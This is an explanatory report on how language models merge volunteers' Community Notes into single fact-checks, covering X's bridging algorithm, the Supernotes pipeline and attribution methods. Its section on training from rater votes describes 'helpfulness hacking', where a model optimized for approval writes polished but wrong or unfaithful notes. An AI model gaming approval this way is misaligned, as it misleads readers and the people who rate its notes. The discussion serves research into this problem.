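# Faithfulness of AI summaries that merge several people's claims

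## What it means to merge claims faithfully

Language models can read texts by several people and write a single text that represents them all. A social network might use this to combine a handful of volunteers' corrections into one fact-check. A citizens' assembly might use it to turn hundreds of opinions into a consensus statement, which is a text that people with differing views can all endorse. The model's output is a merged summary, and the statements in the original human-written texts are the source claims. A merged summary is faithful if it contains only what its sources contain, with the same strength and conditions that their authors gave.

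Much of this report concerns Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to posts. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can see both a merged note and the material it was made from.

### How Community Notes works

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors need six months on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025). They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' final status. A note has at most 280 characters and, under X's rules for developers of AI note writers, must include a link to a source.

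Other contributors then rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm assigns it one of three statuses: Currently Rated Helpful, Currently Rated Not Helpful or, if raters have not reached consensus, Needs More Ratings. Only a note with helpful status appears to everyone, beneath the post. Since September 2025 AI programs may propose notes too, though people still rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reported that one AI writer, which X runs, produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. X has also begun to offer Collaborative Notes, which a model drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*).

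In the pilot, the note with the most helpful ratings won. That worked badly, because contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side. X replaced the count with what it calls a bridging algorithm, and X now tells users that a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The algorithm has to work out who holds which point of view from the ratings alone. It does so by fitting this equation to every rating on record:

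predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The rater intercept captures how lenient a person is in general. The rater's and note's factors are positions on a line, and *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes the sign of a factor as the camp that a rater or note belongs to. For a note at 0.4, the model adds 0.2 to the predicted rating if the rater is on the same side at 0.5, and subtracts 0.2 if the rater is at −0.5. If everyone who likes the note is on one side, the factors explain most of the approval and leave little for the note intercept to explain. When people on both sides like it, no position on the line can explain their ratings, so the fit has to raise the note intercept. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the model, therefore uses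 the note intercept to measure helpfulness, because a high intercept requires approval from raters with diverse factors.

To be displayed, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks. The fitting procedure penalizes large intercepts, which makes it harder for notes with few ratings to qualify. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) quantifies this effect. It starts with what remains of each rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. The note intercept is the average of these remainders over the note's k ratings, multiplied by k / (k + 8.97), as though the note had about nine extra ratings that counted as zero in the average. A note with 10 ratings therefore needs an average of about 0.76, compared with 0.44 for a note with 100. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that still needed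 more ratings and had cleared every other check in a reconstruction of the scorer. About a third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings. Statuses lock after two weeks, and only about 9% of all notes are ever shown publicly, which leaves many stalled notes for a model to merge.

This score is calculated only from ratings, without comparing a note's wording with the page it links to or with the other notes on the same post. A merged note that misrepresents its sources can therefore still pass 0.40 if people on both sides like it. The model also defines those sides by a single axis. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it on 212.9 million ratings, they found a second kind of disagreement that this axis cannot represent, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, the share displayed fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as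 this second kind of disagreement grew. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether those notes should have been displayed.

### Three notes about medical debt

A Supernote is a note that a model writes from several existing Community Notes and that a scoring system selects for predicted broad approval. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea and opens with a worked example small enough to analyze in full.

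The post announced that President Biden, if reelected, would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans. Three volunteers had proposed notes, and all three notes still had the status "Needs More Ratings."

The first volunteer wrote that the president has no authority to cancel debt, that the Supreme Court "ruled on previous attempt to cancel student loans", and that Biden could not keep the promise. The volunteer linked to an NPR story about the ruling. The second wrote that Biden was not going to do it, because he was already the sitting president, so reelection would change nothing, and because he did not have the power. As a source, this volunteer gave a "common sense" web address, apparently as a joke. The third wrote only that the administration "plans to ban medical debt from credit reports", and linked to ABC News.

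The first of the Supernote's two sentences says that Biden cannot cancel medical debt "unilaterally" and uses the words "as indicated by" to give the Supreme Court's decision about student loans as the reason. The second begins with "However" and adds that his administration "is working to ban medical debt from credit reports". The Supernote includes both the NPR and ABC links. It is better written than any of the three notes, and most readers would probably take it for a fair summary of them.

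### Faithfulness and truth

A faithful summary accurately represents its sources, including their mistakes. If ABC's report were wrong and the administration had no such plan, the third note would be false. The second half of the Supernote would also be false, even if the model had copied the note's claim accurately.

A summary can also be accurate without being faithful. The model added the word "unilaterally", which none of the three volunteers wrote. The word probably makes the sentence more accurate, since a president acting with Congress can do things that a president acting alone cannot. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that describes water as odorless is correct but unfaithful.

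Researchers disagree about whether a summary is at fault when it adds true information that its source doesn't contain. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination: intrinsic, where the model misuses material from the source, and extrinsic, where it adds material from elsewhere. For example, one system in the study summarized an article about the race for London mayor and correctly gave the election year as 2016, which the article never mentioned. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

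Their position seems reasonable for a news digest, because the reader cares more about the election than about what one journalist wrote down. It fits a merged fact-check less well. There the reader takes the text as the judgment of several volunteers, but none of them has checked a sentence that the model added. The reader also can't tell from the text whether an addition is true, so somebody has to check it against the world, which the volunteers were supposed to have done already.

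Community Notes complicates this further because it relies on consensus among contributors with different perspectives, not on a note's truth or its faithfulness to sources. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with professional fact-checking, which aims at a truth that evidence can establish. Raters could approve a merged note that is true but misreports its sources, or reject one that is faithful to three accurate notes because they dislike its conclusion.

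### What goes wrong when sources are joined

Three errors come up throughout the research. A merged summary makes an unsupported claim when it states something that no source states or implies. It loses a caveat when it repeats a claim but leaves out a condition, limit or expression of doubt that the author attached to it. It blurs attribution when the reader can no longer tell which source a statement comes from.

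Models can make the first two errors even when summarizing a single text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists traps to use when writing invented finance articles, each meant to tempt a model into a particular mistake. In one, a company that "may acquire" another becomes a company that will. In another, use of digital advice tools rises 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific during one quarter, and the summary reports a 12% rise without those limits. The second case shows that dropping a caveat can itself create an unsupported claim. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of errors in model output, sorts them into insertions, substitutions and deletions that introduce an unsupported fact. Deleting "among retail clients" leaves a broader claim that nobody made, but a check for added words would miss it because every remaining word is in the source.

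Two other errors in the catalogue bear more directly on merging. In the first, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt, but the summary describes it as expanding both businesses in both cities. In the second, an article reports two events with no causal link, and the summary presents the first as leading to the second. The writer of a single article has usually decided how the facts relate, and a summarizer can follow that lead. Volunteers who write separate notes leave no such guidance, so the merging model has to supply the connections itself, and words like "because", "however" and "as a result" are themselves claims about how one fact bears on another. Some of the passages that Bao and colleagues used were designed to exploit this weakness by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession so that a model would mix them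 up.

Merging also requires choosing how strongly to state a claim. If one volunteer writes that a drug "may help" and another that it "works", the merged claim has to use one wording for both. Sources may also contradict each other, which a single article seldom does, and then the model must choose one claim, report the disagreement, or use a phrase vague enough to cover both. Attribution hardly matters with one source, since everything in the summary comes from the same place, but with three it shows who made a claim and how many people made it.

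### Entailment as a test

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Researchers can check a summary's faithfulness by asking whether the source entails each sentence of the summary. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores matched human judgments of faithfulness better than the usual measures of overlap with a reference summary, and many automatic checkers since then have been based on entailment.

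In the medical-debt note, the change from "debt" to "medical debt" passes the test because medical debt is a kind of debt. The added word "unilaterally" also passes, since a president with no authority to cancel debt cannot cancel it unilaterally. But the first volunteer denied the authority outright, and "unilaterally" leaves room for cancellation with help from Congress. The new sentence is therefore weaker than the original, and whether it is faithful depends on how strictly one applies the requirement to preserve strength.

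A yes-or-no verdict cannot represent such a case. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) makes this criticism of FactCC, an early checker that labels each sentence as entailed or not, because it does not distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. The test also misses omissions because it starts from the summary. If a model dropped two of the three notes, every remaining sentence could still pass. Detecting omissions requires starting from the sources and measuring coverage, the share of important source claims that appear in the merged summary.

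When a summary draws on several sources, a checker must decide what to test it against. Suppose one volunteer notes that a new rule covers all hospital bills, and another notes that a certain man's debt is a hospital bill. A merged summary concludes that the rule covers his debt. The two notes together entail this, but neither does alone, and the first volunteer might have objected that the rule has exceptions. A checker that combines all the notes into one document will accept the conclusion. If the notes contradict each other, the checker has a worse problem, since in strict logic a contradictory document entails any statement. Testing against each note separately avoids both problems, but then an accurate sentence that reports one fact from each note fails, because no single note contains both. The solution is to split everything into single claims first.

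### The medical-debt note, claim by claim

| Claim in the Supernote | Nearest source claim | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biden lacks authority to cancel medical debt | Note 1: no authority to cancel debt. Note 2: no power to do this | Narrower wording; harmless |
| The limit applies to acting "unilaterally" | None | New qualification; arguable |
| The Supreme Court ruled on student loan forgiveness | Note 1 | Harmless |
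| That ruling indicates a lack of authority over medical debt | Note 1 sets the ruling beside its "no authority" claim | Hint becomes explicit evidence; arguable |
| The administration is working to ban medical debt from credit reports | Note 3: it plans to | Intention becomes activity; arguable, though slight |
| The ban contrasts with the lack of authority ("However") | None | New relation between two notes; arguable |
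| Absent | Note 1: Biden could not keep the promise | Follows from the first row; harmless |
| Absent | Note 2: he is not going to do it | Prediction dropped; harmless |
| Absent | Note 2: he is already president, so reelection changes nothing | Separate argument dropped; arguable |

The Supernote uses the phrase "as indicated by" to present a ruling on student loans as evidence about medical debt. In the first note, only a comma connects the lack of authority to the ruling. Whether a ruling on student loans settles anything about hospital bills is a legal question, and none of the volunteers argued it. But the first volunteer went on to conclude that Biden could not keep "this campaign promise", which was about medical debt, so he or she evidently meant the ruling as a reason. The phrase is therefore a fair reading of the note, though firmer than the volunteer's own wording. Both halves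 of the inference also come from that note, so the model did not combine two people's facts here.

The summary's "However" is that case, and it is easier to miss. The third volunteer may have been correcting the post, by explaining that the real news was about credit reports and the poster had garbled it. After "However", the same fact reads as a consolation, something the administration is doing for debtors even though it cannot cancel what they owe. The summary keeps the facts but loses the volunteer's correction, if it was meant as one.

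None of the three volunteers hedged, so the example has no proper caveat that a summary could drop. The closest thing is the word "plans", which leaves open that nothing has happened yet, whereas "is working to" reports activity. The ABC article might well show that the stronger phrase is true, but the phrase would still go beyond the third note, which contains only a plan.

Some of the omissions are deliberate. De and colleagues screen out candidates that contain speculation or opinion, and they remark that the second note might seem argumentative or partisan to readers. That is reason enough to drop "He's not going to do it", but it does not justify the Supernote's omission of the point that Biden was already president, which was a fact. The argument built on that fact was the only objection in the three notes that did not depend on a reading of his legal powers or on the credit-report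 plan, so it would still stand if the legal claim turned out to be wrong.

Those readers also can't tell which volunteer made a claim or how many agreed with it. Two volunteers denied that Biden had the power, one of them citing a joke as a source. One mentioned the court, and one mentioned credit reports. The Supernote presents all of this in the same even tone. Its links to NPR and ABC let readers check the facts, but don't identify the volunteers behind each claim. Readers also have no way to learn that none of the three notes had won approval across viewpoints.

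Readers could count between zero and four errors in the medical-debt note. No sentence contradicts a source, but a strict reader would object to the additions "unilaterally", "as indicated by", "is working to" and "However". Bao and colleagues found similar disagreement among 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors. The annotators used the label "benign" for additions that a reader would accept or welcome, "questionable" for cases where the answer depends on whom you ask, and "unwanted" for clear errors. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, they reached 0.748 on summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong. Agreement fell to 0.58 when questionable cases were included as a separate category and benign additions were counted as clean. Any published error rate for merged summaries therefore depends on how researchers counted the questionable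 cases, which include nearly everything disputable in the medical-debt note.

People who look at the same evidence disagree about whether models should merge claims at all. Some favor merging because one balanced text can combine context scattered across several notes and gain approval that none of those notes got alone. Others would keep the sources separate, each in its author's own words, so that readers can see who claimed what and where the authors differ. A third group would accept a merged text only if readers can trace every claim in it to the notes it came from.

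## The case for one merged correction

Supporters of merging first point out that the present system rarely shows readers a note. De and colleagues report that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever reached the public. They also put the share of posts that did get one at 12.5%, which is slightly inconsistent, but both figures show that most posts never get a public note. Notes on health claims also rarely reach readers. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, found that 87.9% of the 30,791 they collected never left "Needs More Ratings". The first note arrived a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a first verdict.

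Some of the unseen notes are inaccurate and should stay unseen, but De and colleagues think that many others contain useful context and fail for two reasons. First, a note needs approval from raters with opposing views, and a one-sided note puts off those who don't already agree with it. Second, each volunteer often supplies only part of the context. In the medical-debt example, a reader of any single note would learn about the limits on the president's power or about the plan for credit reports, but not both. A model that reads all the notes can combine their information and drop the one-sided tone. When De and colleagues tested this, participants chose the merged note over the best existing one about three-quarters of the time.

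The way ratings are scored also favors a single merged note. Under the formula that Laprevotte worked out, a note with 10 ratings needs an average of about 0.76 after the usual subtractions, whereas a note with 30 needs only 0.52. Three notes that split 30 ratings evenly would therefore each need a much higher average than one note that collects all 30. Many notes on X get few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than 10, which is in effect the minimum for helpful status. However, a merged note starts with no ratings, so it gains from this only if raters see it instead of the separate notes.

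Merging also requires several notes on the same post. By October 2024 volunteers had written about 1.28 million notes on 738,000 posts, or roughly 1.7 per post. At most 37% of those posts can have had three notes, the number De and colleagues waited for in their experiment. Wu and colleagues argue that this dependence on several human-written notes limits the method's practical use.

### How a Supernote is made

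In the system De and colleagues built, a model writes many merged notes for each post and a scoring system keeps one. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 100 candidates per post. The model received the post, some of the eligible notes and the tags that raters had attached to those notes, such as "Argumentative or biased language". To make the candidates differ, the researchers varied which notes the model received and in what order, and increased the randomness of its output. One candidate for the medical-debt post might draw on all three notes and another on only two.

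They asked the model to summarize the main points in a text that could "replace all existing notes" and would maximize consensus among raters with diverse opinions. They also asked for unbiased language, good sources and no more than 280 characters, and told the model not to add or make up facts.

To choose among the candidates, De and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a given rater would vote on a given note. The network takes 1,026 numbers as input, of which 512 represent the text of the post, 512 represent the text of the note, and two represent the rater's leniency and viewpoint, which the Community Notes model estimates from that person's past ratings. It outputs a probability for each of the three possible votes. The researchers sorted 2.1 million real ratings by date, trained the network on the earliest 80% and tested it on the latest 10%, where it reached an AUC of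 0.85. AUC here is roughly the chance that the network gives a higher "helpful" probability to a "helpful" vote than to a different vote, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A simulated jury then votes on each candidate. The program picks raters at random from the whole Community Notes population and draws each one's vote from the probabilities the network predicts, so a juror with a 60% chance of voting helpful does so 60% of the time. Always taking the likeliest vote turned too many lukewarm jurors into supporters, and the resulting scores differed from the real ones by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 when votes were drawn from the predicted probabilities.

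The Community Notes model turns the votes into a score. The jurors' leniency and viewpoints are already known, so the only unknowns are the note's factor and its intercept. To find them, the model subtracts the global mean and each juror's leniency from that juror's vote, then fits a straight line to the remainders plotted against the jurors' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its intercept, the height at viewpoint zero, is the score. For example, if two jurors at 0.5 have remainders of 0.8 and one juror at −0.5 has a remainder of 0.2, the plain average is 0.6, but the score is 0.5. One juror from each side would give the same score, so packing the jury with one camp doesn't help a note that only that camp likes.

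De and colleagues tested the jury on 2,000 real notes and found that its top-scoring note on a post was also the real raters' favorite in 70% of cases, about twice the rate of guessing. The figure was 76% with two notes to choose from and 49% with more than three. Choosing among up to 100 candidates that all convey much the same thing looks harder still. Picking the top score from such a large pool also favors candidates that the network overrates, so the winner's predicted score is probably too high. The winner still seems better than most of the pool, since people preferred it to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time.

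Candidates also have to pass several filters. A language model judges, yes or no, whether the text is neutral and whether it contains speculation or opinion. Simple rules reject any candidate that is longer than 280 characters, excluding links, or that includes a link that is broken or absent from the original notes. Links were the main problem. The filter rejected 8% of GPT-4o-mini's candidates because of them, usually because the model had cut an address short and occasionally because it had invented one. The rate was 22% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fewer than 2% of candidates failed for being argumentative or unclear.

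Those results are for cheap models from 2024, and broken links now seem to be a minor problem. X sends an AI writer's notes to raters only once at least 95% of the writer's 50 most recent notes have working links. Miller and colleagues account for all 33 AI writers that started this admission test but never published, and none of them failed the link requirement.

### What the filters miss

None of these steps tests whether a sentence in the Supernote follows from the notes. De and colleagues told the model not to invent facts and relied on it to comply. The link filter only checks that a web address came from the notes and leads to a working page, so it would pass a Supernote that attached the NPR story about student loans to the claim about credit reports. It would also pass the second volunteer's joke address if that led to a working page. The model never opens the linked pages, so it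 can't detect when a volunteer has misread one. For future work, De and colleagues suggest giving the model the pages and checking that the sources support the claims.

Using varied subsets of the notes creates a different problem. A candidate may draw on only some of the notes, and the candidate with the highest score wins, so predicted votes determine whose contribution is left out. De and colleagues count the use of subsets as a strength, since it helps the system find the most useful notes. But no rule requires a candidate to include important claims, and a claim that half the raters dislike will lower the score of every candidate that includes it. A contested fact can therefore be left out however well sourced it is. De and colleagues also used predicted scores to choose their prompt, keeping the template with the highest average score and the fewest filter violations.

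X requires every note to label the post as either misinformed or potentially misleading, or as not misleading, and De and colleagues merge only notes with the first label. If three volunteers propose corrections and a fourth explains that the post is a joke, they leave out the fourth note, and the Supernote reads as though everyone had agreed that a correction was needed. One can defend this exclusion because a text meant to correct a post has little room for someone who wants no correction, and raters who agree with the fourth volunteer can still vote the Supernote down.

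But the excluded notes contain advice that models seem to need. Raters most often criticize AI-written notes for being unnecessary, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and reported the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Among raters with some objection to a note, 36.6% marked the AI's notes as not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. It wrote without seeing any existing notes, so it had no warning that a note might be unnecessary. A model that merges notes could see such warnings, but the Supernotes rule excludes them.

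### Leaving the decision to raters

Merging can be defended even if the model sometimes gets things wrong. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose that people and models both write notes, which would compete in one pool, and that only people rate them. The group includes all four Supernotes researchers and other members of the Community Notes team. They think the public trusts Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it matters much less who drafts them. Models can search and synthesize quickly, while people are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at judging how others will read a post.

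Li and colleagues also propose training models on the votes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would vote on a draft, the Community Notes formula would turn the predicted votes into a score, and training would push the writing model toward drafts that score well. De and colleagues use much the same simulated jury to pick a Supernote, whereas Li and colleagues would use it to train the model that writes the note.

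Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimized for helpful votes may learn to write notes that are polished and seem neutral but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for nearly any claim. They also worry about a bland, uniform style, "optimally inoffensive", that passes because nobody objects to it.

In a merged note, the same pressure could affect small words. A note might lose votes for an awkward exception or a "may" that makes it sound unsure, and gain votes for a "because" that turns two volunteers' facts into one neat argument. A Supernote that dropped the exception and the "may" and added the "because" would be unfaithful, but it might contain nothing that a rater would recognize as false.

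Wu and colleagues offer some evidence of how often raters approve notes that misuse their sources. They had GPT-4.1 check 634 approved health notes for whether the cited page was relevant and, if it was, whether the note represented it correctly. About 11% failed the first check and another 14% failed the second, a quarter of the notes in total. Two human experts then reviewed the 89 notes that failed the second check and found claims that the source didn't support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions broader than the evidence. In one note that failed the first check, a volunteer answered a false claim about vaccines and heart disease by citing an American Heart Association page that never mentions Covid vaccines.

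Wu and colleagues showed that raters approve badly sourced notes. They conclude that raters mistake fluency for accuracy, but they didn't measure fluency, and a rater who already knows that a vaccine claim is false may approve the correction without opening the link. Either way, a "helpful" vote is weak evidence that anyone has compared the note with its source.

People wrote all of those notes, but the same study also tested a model. Given the pages that the volunteers had cited, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote notes that passed both checks 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the volunteers' own approved notes. For notes that raters had rejected, the figures were 70.5% and 44.3%. GPT-4.1 may favor prose by other models, but these gaps are wide. The results support using a model that reads the evidence, but the Supernotes model reads only the notes, so it would copy the volunteers' mistakes about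 their sources into a text that raters like better.

In Li and Bakker's field test, raters near the political center scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters praised the AI's sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%). Among raters with objections, fewer complained of argument or bias in the AI's notes (15.4% against 22.3%), while similar shares called the notes incorrect (24.0% for the AI's notes and 22.6% for human notes). Because the AI drew fewer objections overall, these similar shares don't mean that raters saw just as many mistakes in its notes. Still, the AI's advantage was in tone and sourcing, as one would expect if polish strongly affects ratings.

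X already selects notes for rater approval on a large scale, but these notes are newly written rather than merged. Miller and colleagues describe a version of Grok, X's own model, that they trained on what people had previously found helpful. Their system drafts several notes, keeps the most promising, rejects those that another model predicts will fail with raters, and deletes published drafts that get bad early votes, sometimes after only three votes. It also has a source check that the Supernotes pipeline lacks. For posts with images or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. To support a claim that a picture is old, the source must contain that picture.

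Collaborative Notes is the closest thing to merging on the platform. According to Engadget, the system reviews contributors' suggestions and then determines whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. Contributors still vote on the result, but a model controls which of their points are included.

People have the final say, but to judge whether a Supernote is faithful, a rater would have to read it beside the original notes. Li and colleagues imagine a future in which raters evaluate how faithfully a model has integrated people's contributions. The rating tags that De and colleagues list include one for sources that don't support the note, but none for a merged note that misreports the notes behind it. To help raters, Li and colleagues also suggest having one model attack a note, looking for misused sources and counter-evidence, while another defends it. The rater would then judge the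 argument. This would help most with merged notes if the attacking model were given the original notes.

Mistakes in a proposed note can also spread even if raters reject it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note claiming that MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston was really from 2017. The note was wrong and never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it. A draft that combines several volunteers' notes would look more authoritative in a screenshot than any single note.

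### Building notes from replies

Volunteers take hours to write even one note, while ordinary users often answer a misleading post within minutes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, measured the difference on 1,841 misleading posts with more than 2.2 million direct replies. They counted a reply as fact-checking if it disputed the post with a reason or evidence, so "fake news!" alone didn't qualify. Such a reply came before the first note on 99.4% of the posts. The median wait was about six minutes for a reply and 9.7 hours for a note. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could extract the recurring objections and links from these replies and merge them into a draft, much as De and colleagues merge notes. Nobody would then have to wait for several volunteers to write notes.

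The 99.4% is less impressive than it looks, because the posts averaged about 1,200 direct replies each and a post needed only one qualifying reply to count. A single misclassified reply was also enough, and the classifier agreed with human labels on about 91% of a 100-reply test set. Zhang and colleagues found that 79% of 100 comparison posts, which had neither a note nor a request for one, also got a fact-checking reply within two hours. The share of fact-checking replies distinguishes the groups better. It was about 15% for the misleading posts and 1.5% for the comparison posts, so a burst of such replies is a reasonable sign that a post needs attention.

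Replies are much weaker material for a merged note. Zhang and colleagues classified them by intent to correct, not by accuracy, and they warn of false debunking, in which users flood a report of a real violent event with confident claims that it never happened. A model that searches for recurring objections would find this false claim first, and it could easily treat repetition as independent agreement.

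Zhang and colleagues would give priority to replies with evidence that someone can verify. Such replies may be scarce, since only 1,734 of the 336,760 fact-checking replies linked to a recognized fact-checking site, and they were concentrated on 359 posts. Others may have linked to news reports or official documents, which the study didn't count. But replies, unlike proposed notes, don't have to include a source, so a model that merged them would often have only people's assertions to work from. Even a perfectly faithful summary would repeat any errors in those assertions.

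## The case for keeping each source visible

A platform can avoid a merging model's mistakes by displaying the best existing note unchanged, or several notes side by side. Few researchers argue for this outright, but the big platforms assume it in their rules. X tells users that its own teams can't edit notes. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, nobody can edit a submitted note, though its author can delete it. Li and colleagues likewise propose that people and models write competing notes and that raters choose among them.

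### What separate notes preserve

Readers can weigh evidence better if they can see who claimed what. Agreement between two people who used different sources is better evidence than agreement between two people who read the same article, and a merged text hides the difference. Separate notes don't prove independence, because contributors can read the notes already proposed before writing their own, but readers can at least compare the links in each note.

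A separate note also has one author who is responsible for it. Suppose the first volunteer in the medical-debt example realizes they misread the court ruling. On Meta, they could delete the note, which would remove the claim. In a Supernote, the claim would stay up unless somebody had kept track of its source.

Separate notes keep disagreements visible too. If one note reports 30 deaths and another reports 47, a reader who sees both knows the figure is disputed. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) tested several systems on 245 news stories whose sources gave diverging accounts. An ordinary model that summarized them with citations reported both sides of only 18% of the conflicts, and typically gave a single figure as if the sources agreed.

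Finally, an existing note has no new wording to check, which saves work, but that doesn't mean anyone checked the old wording. About a quarter of the approved health notes that Wu and colleagues examined misused their sources, and displaying those notes verbatim would preserve the errors.

A more basic objection is to consensus as the test of a correction. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, argue that Community Notes treats facts as open to negotiation and risks favoring popularity over truth. Notes on contentious political issues rarely win approval from both sides, so the system can suppress a correct check on a political claim even when the facts are clear. (Michiel Bakker, one of the authors, also worked on Supernotes.)

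Their objection is a good argument against optimizing a merged note for approval, but it applies equally to picking the best single note, because X uses the same ratings to pick it. The objection would support showing several notes without requiring consensus, or giving professionals a larger role, which is what Augenstein and colleagues want. But without a consensus test, the public would also see false notes, like the one that misdated the footage of the Boston protest.

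Defenders of merging reply that separate notes are fragments and that readers seldom see them. A platform could ask raters to approve all three medical-debt notes as a set, which would keep each author's words, but readers would have to work out how the notes fit together. They could do that with three notes, but not with the thousands of statements that a public consultation collects. For collections that large, the second view is that statements should be merged, but every claim should be traceable to its source.

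### Choosing the passages first

Most systems that cite sources point to whole documents, so the reader has to search for the relevant line. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual order by having the model choose its evidence before it writes.

Their method has three steps. First, the model copies useful passages word for word, and a program discards any it can't find in the sources. Second, the model sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write, and puts the groups in order. Third, it writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group, with the earlier sentences in view. The passages in each group then serve as that sentence's citation. With the medical-debt notes, the two denials of Biden's power might form one group and the credit-report plan another.

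The method ensures that the cited words exist and were in the model's input when it wrote the sentence, but not that they support everything the sentence says. When human annotators checked summaries of several news articles, they found 79.9% of sentences fully supported by the cited passages, compared with 89.3% for a system that cited whole documents. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the new method, since a whole document is far more likely to contain a detail missing from a short passage. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited passage or the one next to it. The short citations also cut the time for a check from 47 seconds to 22.

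The method has a weakness that matters more for merged fact-checks than for news. Slobodkin and colleagues give the model its earlier sentences so that the text flows better, partly through better connecting words. But a "However" at the start of a sentence relates it to the previous sentence, which the model wrote from a different group of passages. The citation therefore can't support the "However", which in the medical-debt note was the only word linking two volunteers' facts.

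A later paper, *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025), also has a model pick out highlights from a long document before summarizing it. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this raised an entailment-based faithfulness score from 48 to 66. A second score, which checks facts one by one, rose only from 0.900 to 0.911, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the measure.

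### Building sentences from quotations

A stricter approach puts the sources' own words into the output. Slobodkin and colleagues describe SEMQA, a 2023 dataset for training models to answer questions by copying factual passages and joining them with short phrases the models write themselves. A program can confirm every copied passage by matching strings, without judging its meaning.

This prevents changes like the one from "plans to" to "is working to". A quotation can still leave out the author's next sentence, and the model still writes the connecting phrases. A note that quoted the first and third volunteers exactly but joined them with "However" would contain the same unsupported contrast as the Supernote.

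Quotations also read less well than paraphrase. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared outputs that ranged from lists of extracts to free paraphrase. People rated the freest paraphrases, written by GPT-4 with a search tool, over 200% more useful than lists of extracts. But the share of the text with a supporting citation fell by more than half, and people took three times as long to check a cited sentence as they did with quotations. Quotations worked into a single response were much more fluent than a list of extracts, so they may be a reasonable compromise for a note of two or three sentences.

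### Tying sentences to claims

Neither method records when two passages in different sources make the same claim. This is a serious gap for a merged fact-check, because readers want to know how many volunteers agreed. Guan's system, CAMS, fills this gap by working with individual claims.

CAMS first has a model split each source into claims and copy out the exact words behind each one. The model must also make each claim understandable on its own. The second volunteer's "He does not have the power to do this" would become something like "Biden does not have the power to cancel medical debt", with the original words stored beside it. A program then searches the source for the quotation and drops the claim if it can't find it.

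Next, CAMS groups claims that mean the same thing. The claims must be worded similarly, and each must also entail the other, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look nearly identical. Without the entailment check, the share of grouped pairs that really matched fell from 90% to 71%. The first volunteer wrote that the president can't cancel debt, and the second that he can't do "this", meaning cancel medical debt. The first claim entails the second but not the reverse, so the check should keep them apart, though one sentence could still cite both. CAMS also flags claims that contradict each other, so that the summary can report both sides.

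Finally, a model writes the summary from the selected claims and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. CAMS deletes any sentence whose identifiers it can't read. Another model checks the remaining sentences against the quoted words, and CAMS repairs or drops those that fail.

Guan guarantees only that every summary sentence leads to a specific passage in a real source. This holds however badly the models perform, because a stored table connects the two. The passage may still fail to support the sentence. The model may have misread it or replaced "he" with the wrong person, the program may have matched the quotation to the wrong place, the grouping may have joined claims that differ, or the final check may be wrong. Annotators judged 89% of the claims in CAMS summaries fully supported.

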